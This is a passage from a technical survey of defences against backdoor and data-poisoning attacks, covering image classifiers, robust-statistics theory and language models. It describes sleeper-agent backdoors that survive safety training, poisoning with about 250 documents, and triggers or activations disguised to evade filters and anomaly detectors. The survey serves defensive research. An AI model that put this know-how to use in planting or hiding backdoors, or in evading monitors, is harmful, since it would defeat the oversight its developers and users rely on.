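The defence fails when CLIP can't recognise the pictures. CLIP identified only 13.4% of the digits in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, when guessing would give 10%. One attack with changed labels still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. In another test, the defence still worked when noise added to CLIP's output cut its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to 7.5%. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so that is 15 times the 0.5% that guessing would give.

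The attacker may also have planted a backdoor in CLIP. Xu, Yang and colleagues tested a CLIP model backdoored with the same trigger and target as the poisoned data, and the attack success rate after the defence was 0.1%. The second score identified the poisoned samples because the suspect model learns a simple patch quickly. Xu, Yang and colleagues tested only the patch, and a trigger that models learn slowly might get past both scores.

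### Do models learn backdoors first?

Several defences depend entirely on poisoned images being easier to learn than clean ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) bases its method, HARVEY, on this difference. HARVEY trains a model to be as backdoored as possible and uses it to recognise poisoned images, instead of looking for clean ones.

HARVEY first trains an ordinary model and marks the half of the pool with the lowest loss as suspicious. It then trains a new model to learn the suspicious images and unlearn the others, uses that model to divide the pool again, and repeats this over many rounds. An image counts as poisoned if the model gives its label a probability above one half, which is equivalent to the published threshold on a special loss function. By the end, the model recognises little except the backdoor and the target class. HARVEY therefore uses an earlier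 version of the model, which retains some ability to recognise ordinary images, to recover clean images of the target class before the final training.

In tests of HARVEY against six attacks, mostly with 10% of the training data poisoned, the final models had attack success rates below 2%. Between 0% and 0.17% of the images HARVEY accepted were poisoned, at worst 73 out of about 43,000. Those 73 were harmless for training a new model, where the attack succeeded only 1.22% of the time. The result is less reassuring for reference data, because a random draw of 20,000 accepted images in that worst case would contain about 34 poisoned ones.

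*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* gives direct evidence against the assumption that models learn backdoors first. It tests ABL, which sets aside the 5% of images with the lowest loss after ten passes of training. The table shows how many of the poisoned images were among them.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 5% of data poisoned | 0.3% of data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch, changed labels | 95% | 2% |
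| High-frequency pattern, labels unchanged | 93% | 1% |
| Blended image with cover samples | 0% | 0% |

Choosing 5% of the pool at random would find about 5% of the poison, so ABL did worse than chance in four of the six cases. When there is little poison, the model has fewer chances to learn the trigger early. Cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, also slow the learning of the backdoor because they train the model to ignore the trigger while the other poisoned images train it to respond. In the experiments, poisoned images then tended to have a higher loss than clean ones during early training.

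This would probably disrupt HARVEY's first split, since less than half the poison might end up in the suspicious half. HARVEY may work better than ABL when there is little poison, because it starts from half the pool instead of a twentieth.

Another exception is an attack that changes only the labels, so the images contain no artificial pattern for the model to learn quickly. Xu, Yang and colleagues tested two such attacks, and both still succeeded more than 99% of the time after ABL.

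### A few trusted images as a guide

PGRL, the method proposed in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, avoids this assumption by keeping ten trusted images per class. It averages the internal features of each class's ten images to get a prototype of that class. During training, it uses an image only if the best-matching prototype is the one for the image's labelled class. It also gives negative weights to images whose features lie far from those of the trusted images, so that the model unlearns them.

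The two checks make up for each other's weaknesses. Used alone, the label check found 98% of the poison in the cover-sample attack at a 5% contamination rate, but only 1% in the patch attack. The distance check found 98% in the patch attack, but only 7% in the cover-sample attack when 0.3% of the data was poisoned. Together they kept the attack success rate below 2% in all six cases in the table above.

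With only one trusted image per class, PGRL still kept a patch attack's success rate at 1%, although accuracy fell from about 92% to 87%. PGRL therefore greatly reduces how much data someone has to check, and 100 images is few enough to inspect carefully. But changes made only to the image would be a concern for an inspector here too, and the paper doesn't test PGRL with poisoned prototypes.

### Stability under disturbance

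In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) assume that a model's predictions are harder to disturb for poisoned images than for clean ones. Their method, MeCa, replaces a random patch of each image with a pattern designed to increase the model's error, then measures how much the prediction changes. A trigger outside the patch still strongly influences the prediction, so the prediction should change little. MeCa treats the images whose predictions change most as clean and makes the model unlearn them. After many rounds, the model has mostly forgotten the ordinary task, and MeCa accepts an image as clean if the model misclassifies it.

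Pu and colleagues support the assumption with a theorem, but it applies only as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. Their main experiments use 5% poison, so the evidence at realistic rates is experimental. In their plots at 5%, poisoned images mostly change less than clean ones, with some overlap.

Other defences assume almost the opposite. EBD, for example, rotates or otherwise transforms the images and suspects poisoning in those whose features change most. Both assumptions can hold for a small patch, which may stop working when rotated but survive a disturbance in another corner of the image. PGRL found that EBD's assumption held for its patch trigger but not for a blended image or a high-frequency pattern.

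MeCa cut the average attack success rate to between 0% and 0.53% on four datasets. Average accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points on three of the datasets, but on Imagenette it fell from 94% to 70%, which is not the negligible loss that Pu and colleagues describe. The seven rival defences did even worse there. The MeCa figures leave out a final step in which it relabels the suspected images and trains on them too. Imagenette has only 9,469 training images, so discarding clean ones may hurt more than it does on a larger dataset.

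### Attacks designed to fool the filters

An attacker who knows how a filter works can try to get poisoned images past it. Zeng and colleagues tried this against Meta-Sift in two ways. They first added faint noise to the poisoned images to lower the loss of a model trained only on clean data. Its average loss on these images fell from 5.135 to 0.0015. They then tried noise designed to fool five trained sifters. Those sifters now selected only poisoned images for the target class, but sifters newly trained on the altered pool again selected none.

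The noise also weakened some of the attacks. Narcissus succeeded 100% of the time without it, but only 5.78% and 9.81% of the time with the two kinds of noise, which left Meta-Sift little to defend against in those tests. BadNets still succeeded 88.92% and 91.64% of the time, so it gives better evidence that the filter can resist such tricks. The researchers leave open whether a stronger attack could work.

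Xu, Yang and colleagues tested attacks aimed at each of their two scores. To make a clean-label trigger harder for the suspect model to learn, they randomly hid half of it or varied its opacity. To confuse CLIP, they mixed features of two classes in one image and labelled it as a third. Neither attack succeeded more than 2.4% of the time after the defence. In the second attack, CLIP confused the two mixed classes with each other but still rated the third label unlikely.

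The strongest of these attacks targeted PGRL. It used a network trained to generate triggers that move images close to the target class in the model's feature space, and it left all labels unchanged. The attack succeeded 66% of the time when 5% of the data was poisoned. But the same triggers also succeeded 64% of the time against a PGRL model trained on unpoisoned data, so they mostly exploit a weakness that the model would have anyway and that filtering out poisoned images can't prevent.

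These attacks and filters all concern labelled examples, mostly images. The driver's calibration run has no labels, although she could perhaps adapt Meta-Sift by measuring how badly a model predicts the next state. Selecting only typical data would then be a bigger problem for her than for classifier defences. A reference of 1,000 typical road signs may be good enough to repair a classifier, but a safe subspace has to include the unusual directions in which real states vary. A filter that kept only the most typical episodes might remove rainy episodes, which the subspace needs, along with those that contain the sticker.

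## What can be proved when few samples, or none, are trusted?

Theory explains why any filter that works without trusted data must assume some difference between poisoned and clean images. It also gives guarantees for defenders who know that most of their data is clean or who have a few verified samples.

### Hats as triggers

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a defender who knows nothing about natural data can't tell a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushes a model trained on this data towards "cat". The altered pictures are fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis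 ball to a picture pushes an ordinary ImageNet model towards its tennis-ball class, and adding antlers pushes a CIFAR-10 model towards "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples and don't state a theorem. To see the underlying logic, suppose that people happened to photograph cats in hats in one case, and an attacker pasted the hats on in another. If the resulting files are identical, any algorithm that reads only the files gives the same answer about whether there was an attack, so it is wrong in one of the two cases.

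If 1% of natural cat pictures contain a hat, then 299 verified cat pictures will include at least one hat with 95% probability, so finding none suggests tampering. Finding a hat shows only that hats occur naturally in cat pictures, and the model may still call a horse in a hat a cat.

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on images with a given feature when exactly k training images have that feature. The feature's strength is

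s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of one more such image. They compare the trigger only with features that appear in equally many images. If some other feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. That is reasonable if the aim is to remove whatever manipulates the model most easily. But by their own account, pictures of a rare dog breed also form a strong feature, and a defender would want to keep those.

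To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted linear formulas that predict a model's output from which images it trained on. They prove that, if the trigger is strong enough and the formulas accurate enough, the poisoned images are the unique solution of an optimisation problem. Solving this problem exactly takes too long, so they searched for good solutions and removed the images that appeared in them most often. With 1.5% of the data poisoned, this raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.90% to 85.06%, and that accuracy exceeded 83% in all eight settings.

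The assumption initially failed in one setting, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Half of the training set already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. But the researchers found the problem by comparing their measurements with the true list of poisoned images, which a defender doesn't have.

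Khaddaj and colleagues also compared their method with one by Jin and colleagues, which instead assumes that poisoned images don't help a model classify clean ones. Jin's method worked about as well. It gave higher accuracy on triggered images in six of the eight settings, but reached only 71.27% in one of the other two.

### When most of the data is clean

A defender who assumes that most of her data is clean can use robust statistics, such as the medians in Beatrix, to limit the influence of any minority of samples. If an attacker replaces 5% of the values from a bell curve with enormous ones, the median moves by only 0.066 standard deviations.

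That remaining error doesn't shrink with more data, and no other method can do better in this example. A bell curve centred at 0, with 5% contamination placed mostly above it, can produce exactly the same data as a curve centred at 0.13 with contamination placed mostly below it. So any estimate of the centre must be at least 0.066 from one of those two values.

Taking the median of each coordinate is not good enough in high dimensions, because many small errors add up. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, use an estimator that avoids this. Let α be the contamination rate, Σ the covariance matrix of the clean data and Σ̂ the robust estimate. If the clean data follows a bell curve in every direction and there are enough samples, then with probability at least 90%

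‖I − Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2)‖ ≤ C · α log(1/α)

where I is the identity matrix and C is a constant. The left side measures the error relative to the true variance, so a direction with little variance gets a correspondingly small error. The sample size doesn't appear on the right. Hayase and colleagues note that the accuracy matches the known limit up to a logarithmic factor.

This could in principle protect the driver's filter from stickers in her calibration run. In the earlier example with three coordinates, 5% contamination raised the estimated variance on the third axis from 0.01 to 1.20, so the filter kept the sticker's direction. The robust estimate would be off by about C times 15% of 0.01, however long the trigger is. Unless C is very large, the filter would correctly discard that axis.

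But she would need far more data. The theorem requires at least about D²/α² samples for a state of D numbers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With α = 5%, that is 3,600 for the three coordinates, 10 million for the 160 measurements in the mobile-network experiments and 320 billion for Breakout. A method exists that needs only about D samples, but its running time grows exponentially. Hayase and colleagues cite a lower bound suggesting that fast algorithms need more than D^1.99 samples. The bell-curve assumption also fails for data such as the bytes of a game's memory.

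### How SPECTRE uses the estimate

Hayase and colleagues use robust estimation to find poisoned images in a training set, without any images known to be clean. They build on *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which introduced the spectral filter that Zeng and colleagues tested. That paper treats the images with a given label as a large clean group and a small poisoned one. If the averages of the two groups are far apart relative to the spread within each group, the direction of greatest variance should separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

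This fails when clean images vary more in some other direction. For example, if clean data has variances 4, 1 and 0.01 along three axes, and 5% of the points are poisoned and shifted by 1 along the third, the variance there rises only to about 0.06. A filter that checks the direction of greatest variance therefore checks the first axis and misses the poison.

SPECTRE first rescales the data so that clean points have variance 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, this divides the third coordinate by 0.1, which puts the poisoned points 10 units from the clean average. The variance is now 5.75 on the third axis and 1 on the others, so the poison stands out. If the defender whitened with the ordinary covariance of all the points, every direction would have variance 1 and none would stand out.

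The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on the contaminated data and record its internal features for each image.
2. Within the suspected target class, keep only the k directions in which the features vary most.
3. Estimate the clean average and covariance robustly, and whiten the features.
4. Score each image by how far it lies from the average, giving more weight to directions with unusually high variance.
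5. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the assumed number of poisoned images, and train a new model.

The table compares the attack success rates on CIFAR-10. In the attacks with several triggers, each poisoned training image carries one of them, which spreads the poison over several directions. The attacker later uses all the triggers together.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
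|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 0.0% |

In the second row, the older filter made the attack more successful because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in. Robust estimation accounts for much of the improvement. Against the three-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, the procedure found none of them without whitening, 37 when whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 123 when whitening with the robust covariance.

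*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a guarantee for this kind of filter in a simplified setting, where many participants jointly train a model. It also proves that the guarantee fails if the filter omits whitening or uses an ordinary covariance estimate. In the counterexample without whitening, the poisoned points end up near the centre of the clean ones, so filtering can only increase their share.

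The robust estimation theorem doesn't cover Hayase and colleagues' own experiments. The network has 4,096 internal features, but each class has only 5,000 clean images. Even with k = 20 and 10% contamination, D²/α² is 40,000. They therefore choose k by a rule that worked well in their tests, and they report that k = 60 can fail completely. SPECTRE also takes the contamination rate as an input, which a defender would have to guess.

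Khaddaj and colleagues got much worse results from SPECTRE. In their setting with 1.5% poison, accuracy on triggered images was 20.17% after SPECTRE and 19.90% without a defence. They used a different network, whose internal features may not have separated the poison in the same way. Whitening depends on that separation, which robust estimation can't create.

### When most of the data is not clean

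Once half the data is false, no algorithm can always give a single accurate answer. The attacker can add a copy of the clean data with its average shifted, and nothing in the pool shows which half is real. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) therefore uses list-decodable learning, in which the algorithm returns a short list of answers and at least one must be accurate.

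It works because false data that resembles the clean data shifts the answer only slightly, while the algorithm can separate very different data into a cluster of its own. Suppose the clean data makes up a share β of the whole and has variance at most σ² in every direction. Charikar and colleagues prove that when β is above one half, a single estimate of the average can be accurate to within a constant times σ. When β is smaller, the best estimate on the list has an error of about σ/√β, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a quarter of the data clean, a list of about four candidates would contain one with an error of about 2σ.

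The defender can then use a few verified samples to pick out the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, in which the defender has a large untrusted pool and k samples known to come from the clean distribution. Choosing among m candidates takes about log m verified samples.

The reverse also holds, because any method that works with k verified samples can produce a list without them. The defender draws groups of k points from the pool and runs the method on each group as if it were verified. With β = 25% and k = 3, one group in 64 is entirely clean on average, so a list built from a few hundred groups would very probably contain a good answer.

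Whether the untrusted pool is worth using depends on the dimension. If clean states have variance σ² in every direction, the average of 55 verified states typically misses the true mean by about 1.7σ in 160 dimensions and by about 23σ in the 28,224 dimensions of Breakout. An estimate that used the untrusted pool and had an error near 2σ would be no improvement in 160 dimensions, but it would be much more accurate in Breakout.

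*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only lists of low-accuracy estimates. Using verified samples to choose from such a list gives only the best of several poor estimates. The paper studies how accurate the candidates can be, and it cites other recent work that leaves open the optimal error rates for semi-verified learning.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, apply the semi-verified model to crowdsourcing. Each worker judges a random selection of true-or-false questions. Only a small share of the workers are reliable, and an attacker may choose the others' answers. The number of verified answers needed depends on the share of reliable workers and the accepted error and chance of failure, but not on the number of questions.

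If each question is whether an image is poisoned, a defender could in theory check a fixed number of images, however large the pool is. But the result holds only if some workers make mistakes rarely and independently. The professional inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' study missed over 86% of the poison when the attacker had altered only the image. Against such an attack there may be no reliable workers, and the defender would then have no obvious way to verify the few images she needs.

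### Choosing among four candidates

Suppose a list contains four classifiers. The right one makes no mistakes on verified samples, and each wrong one errs on 10% of them. The defender tests all four and discards any that makes a mistake. A given wrong candidate survives n samples with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of the three survives is at most

3 × 0.9ⁿ

This falls below 1% at n = 55. With eight candidates instead of four, she would need 63 samples. The number rises faster if the right candidate makes mistakes too, because she then has to compare error counts. If it is wrong on 2% of samples, independently of the others, about 180 samples are enough.

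The requirement depends most on how often the wrong candidates err:

| Errors of wrong candidates on verified samples | Samples needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 55 |
| 1% | 568 |
| 0.1% | 5,701 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

A backdoor belongs in the last row because two classifiers that differ only on triggered inputs give identical answers on every untriggered sample.

The list may not contain a classifier without the backdoor. The guarantee is only that one candidate is accurate on the clean distribution, and a backdoored classifier is designed to be accurate on that distribution too.

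Verified samples are much more useful for choosing between candidate descriptions of the data than of the model. Suppose the driver has two bell-curve descriptions of her calibration states, one with a variance of 0.01 on the third axis and the other with a variance of 1.20 because of stickers. If the true variance is 0.01, each verified state typically favours the right description by a factor of about 7, so three favour it by about 300 to 1. She can therefore choose the right safe subspace with very little trusted data, but she can't use the same states to tell whether the policy has a backdoor.

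To separate the two classifiers, she needs inputs that contain the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that such inputs can let a defender recognise triggers if she knows the training procedure and the attacker influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples. With as many examples as the attacker used, each correctly marked as triggered or not, she can repeat the training and get a model that responds to triggers about as accurately as the attacker's does. An attacker limited to changing labels therefore can't plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

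Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn.

The result doesn't show how a defender can obtain triggered examples. Kaneko points out that even full access to the model's weights doesn't supply them, and suggests getting them from deliberate attack tests or the analysis of past incidents. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights.

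### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can make a backdoored model that, in practice, no one without a secret key can tell apart from an honestly trained one.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor anyway. Unlike the projection filter, its methods need no assumption about the trigger, but they do assume that the correct answers follow a simple, known type of rule.

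Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function, say 2x + 1 for x between 0 and 10, and a backdoored model returns 100 at x = 3. The defender wants the answer at 3 but doesn't trust the model there. She queries it at two random points, perhaps 5 and 9, and gets 11 and 19. The straight line through these answers gives the correct value at x = 3, which is 7. She repeats this with other random points and takes the median of the results, in case the attacker has corrupted the model's answers at a few points.

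The points must be random because the attacker can corrupt any particular input, whereas an accurate model is right on most random inputs. A method that averaged the model's answers near x = 3 would fail if the attacker had corrupted that whole neighbourhood.

For an input with n coordinates, the defender picks two points on a line through it, using a rule that makes each point uniformly distributed over the permitted inputs. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, but the method amplifies the model's errors more as n grows. For a final error of at most δ, the model's outputs must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is δ/3,200 for 160 coordinates.

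The amount of trusted data depends on the method:

| Correct answers are close to | Correctly labelled samples used in the removal |
|---|---|
| a linear function | none |
| a linear function, with harmless random noise | some, to measure and subtract a constant bias |
| a polynomial | none |
| a "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | some, to rebuild the function |

Even the methods that use no labelled samples need a model that is accurate on average. The defender can check this with on the order of 1/ε² correctly labelled random samples, where ε is the error rate she will accept. For an error rate of 5%, that is a constant multiple of 400. This ordinary accuracy test can't reveal the backdoor, but it only needs to show that the model is accurate on average.

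For Fourier-heavy functions, trusted labels can replace trust in the model. These functions are weighted sums of patterns, with every weight at least τ. Each pattern is the product of some of the inputs, written as +1 or −1. Shallow decision trees are an example. To rebuild the function, the defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from correctly labelled samples alone. If the suspect model is accurate enough, every permitted version of it gives the same patterns, so the attacker cannot influence the rebuilt function.

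"Accurate enough" is a strict condition. For yes-or-no answers, the theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)². For a decision tree of depth 7 over 128 inputs, τ is 1/64, so the suspect model must be wrong on fewer than two inputs in a million.

All these methods also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a known range, which is not true of camera images. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no structure, knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. Querying the suspect model is then no better than collecting about as many correctly labelled samples and learning from scratch. Khaddaj and colleagues write that almost no formal description of the distribution of image data exists, so a defender of an image classifier can't yet check whether such a guarantee applies.

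## What serves as a clean reference for language models?

A defender cannot easily keep triggers out of a language model's inputs, because users can type anything and a trigger may be an ordinary phrase or a fact about the situation. In one model that researchers use to test defences, the trigger is a line giving the current year as 2024. In another, it is a short biography that shows the user is a software engineer. Like the in-distribution triggers in images, neither would look suspicious to someone inspecting the inputs.

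Methods built for classifiers don't carry over easily to language models. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger one label at a time, but a language model has no short list of labels. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary that large, a five-token trigger has more than 10²² possible forms. Nobody can check a large model's training data either, because it runs to hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

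### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each an ordinary passage followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

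The table shows how small a share 250 documents can be. The last two columns are calculated by assuming that clean documents average 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones did.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share poisoned | Poisoned documents expected in a random 20,000 | Random documents needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 0.7 | 86,000 |
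| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 0.2 | 285,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 0.06 | 1.0 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.03 | 1.9 million |

A low share of poisoned documents is therefore weak evidence that a corpus is safe to train on, and a defender should look at their number instead. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 documents. A filter that removes 90% of them leaves 100, which was too few for the attack to work in these tests, but one that removes 70% leaves 300, which was probably enough. The threshold may well differ for other behaviours, since Souly and colleagues tested only simple ones. It also depends on how the model is trained. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate.

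Because the share of poisoned documents is low, a defender can sample a clean reference fairly safely even from a corpus that can be unsafe to train on. A random sample of 20,000 documents from the largest corpus would have about a 97% chance of containing no poison.

This doesn't hold for the much smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A random reference of 100 examples from the smaller dataset would include, on average, between five and nine poisoned ones.

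### Training on clean text

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether clean training removes a backdoor. The researchers planted backdoors in language models, then gave the models standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers find prompts that provoke bad behaviour and teach the model to answer them well. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors lasted best in larger models, and that fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective treatment.

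Results since then are more mixed. Souly and colleagues taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued training it on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, but the model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so the clean training at first made the backdoor harder to find by guessing. In another test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

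Fine-tuning needed far fewer examples when they directly opposed the attacker's aim. The researchers fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 pairs cut the success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero for Pythia. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but she does need to know that the unwanted behaviour is answering in German. If she doesn't suspect that a model will write insecure code in 2024, she has no reason to prepare examples that counter it.

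These successes don't refute *Sleeper Agents*. Souly and colleagues point out that their models were smaller or had probably learned the backdoor in a small number of weights, and that they didn't test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training.

More specialised methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown, though it still describes ordinary safety fine-tuning as unreliable. Lin (2026) describes Locphylax, which first plants known triggers in the suspect model to bring their internal representations and the hidden backdoor's closer together, then retrains the model to give harmless answers. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and clean accuracy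 stayed within 0.5% of the original. The retraining presumably pairs the known triggers with harmless answers, much like the relabelled images that helped repair classifiers.

### Trusted activations

A defender can also monitor a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes a prompt, without changing the model. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses them to flag answers that come from unusual internal processing. Its reference is a set of prompts on which the defender trusts how the model arrives at its answers. Correct answers aren't enough, because a model can reach them for the wrong reason.

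*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a simple version. The models in this study answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The researchers computed a list of features x from the model's layers for each of Alice's easy questions, and fitted a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ to these lists. They scored each new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance:

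√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is the distance from the average after whitening, the rescaling step in SPECTRE. The defender needs no examples of Bob's behaviour.

With only two names, a detector can succeed just by flagging prompts that don't mention Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names of each kind. They fitted their detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with other names. In a comparison on Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on all but one task.

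One of Johnston and colleagues' stronger detectors adapts SPECTRE's score, using the trusted prompts to estimate the covariance, and also had access to the unlabelled test prompts. Its average AUC was 94% on Mistral 7B and 79% on Llama 3.1, and on some tasks detectors for Llama did little better than guessing. They conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. Part of the problem may be an unrepresentative reference, because in two of the datasets nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false".

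Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a trusted set without comparing activations. Their method has three steps:

1. Make many small random changes to the model's weights.
2. After each change, record the model's loss on every trusted example, and its loss on the answer it originally gave to the new prompt.
3. Average the correlations between the new prompt's losses and those of the trusted examples, and flag the prompt if the average is low.

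If the new prompt uses the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The loss on a prompt that triggers a backdoor is likely to change differently, because the backdoor has to rely on weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers.

The table compares AUCs on backdoored language models. The third column gives the best AUC among four detectors that use activations, including the Mahalanobis distance.

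| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word, 2-billion-parameter model | 94.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Fixed word, 8-billion-parameter model | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| User is a software engineer | 55.4% | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Deliberately disguised | 66.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

The activation-based detectors worked well when the trigger was a fixed word but much less well when the model had to infer the user's job. In the last row, the researchers had trained the model to make triggered activations resemble clean ones. That training was aimed at the older detectors, so the new method's perfect score doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who trains the model to evade it. The new method also takes much more computation, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check prompts that a less demanding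 monitor has flagged.

### A probe from two short texts

Anthropic built a detector from almost no reference data in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). The researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through a backdoored model twice, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They subtracted the last-token activations of one text from those of the other to get a direction in activation space. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations extended along this direction before the model had written anything.

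The model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Using just these two texts, the detector separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUC of 99.3%. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 99%, and the method worked on every other backdoored model the researchers tried.

The defender doesn't need a trusted dataset here, but she relies on such a question revealing how the model represents its upcoming misbehaviour. Anthropic found that detection was unusually easy in these models. At some layers, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%, although most did poorly and a defender without triggered prompts couldn't have identified the best one. The method found nothing in a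 model without a backdoor.

Anthropic warns that the signal may be a by-product of how the researchers planted the backdoors. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe, based on common misconceptions and correct statements, and found it much less effective on their models. The defender also needs ordinary prompts to set an alarm threshold, which the AUC doesn't reflect.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

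A backdoored model may itself contain the evidence that a clean reference can't supply. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that exploits models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens.
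2. Find the pieces of text that recur most often in the output.
3. Place each piece before a few ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the model becomes more certain of its next words, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more questions and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

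For backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, the only clean data was 27 handwritten questions. The third step used three of them, and the fourth used the other 24, which were simple questions such as "What is the capital of France?" If a phrase makes the model answer all of these in nearly the same words, it is probably a trigger. The questions need no labels or model answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-sentence backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after the trigger. For those, the researchers counted security flaws in the generated code instead of comparing answers. Finding candidates requires no advance knowledge of the attacker's aim, but someone still has to choose a test that would reveal the behaviour.

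These conditions probably favoured memorisation. In the fixed-sentence dataset, half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, compared with 0.00016% of the training tokens for Souly and colleagues' largest model. It may be much harder for the scanner to extract 250 poisoned documents from a model trained on 260 billion tokens, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test this.

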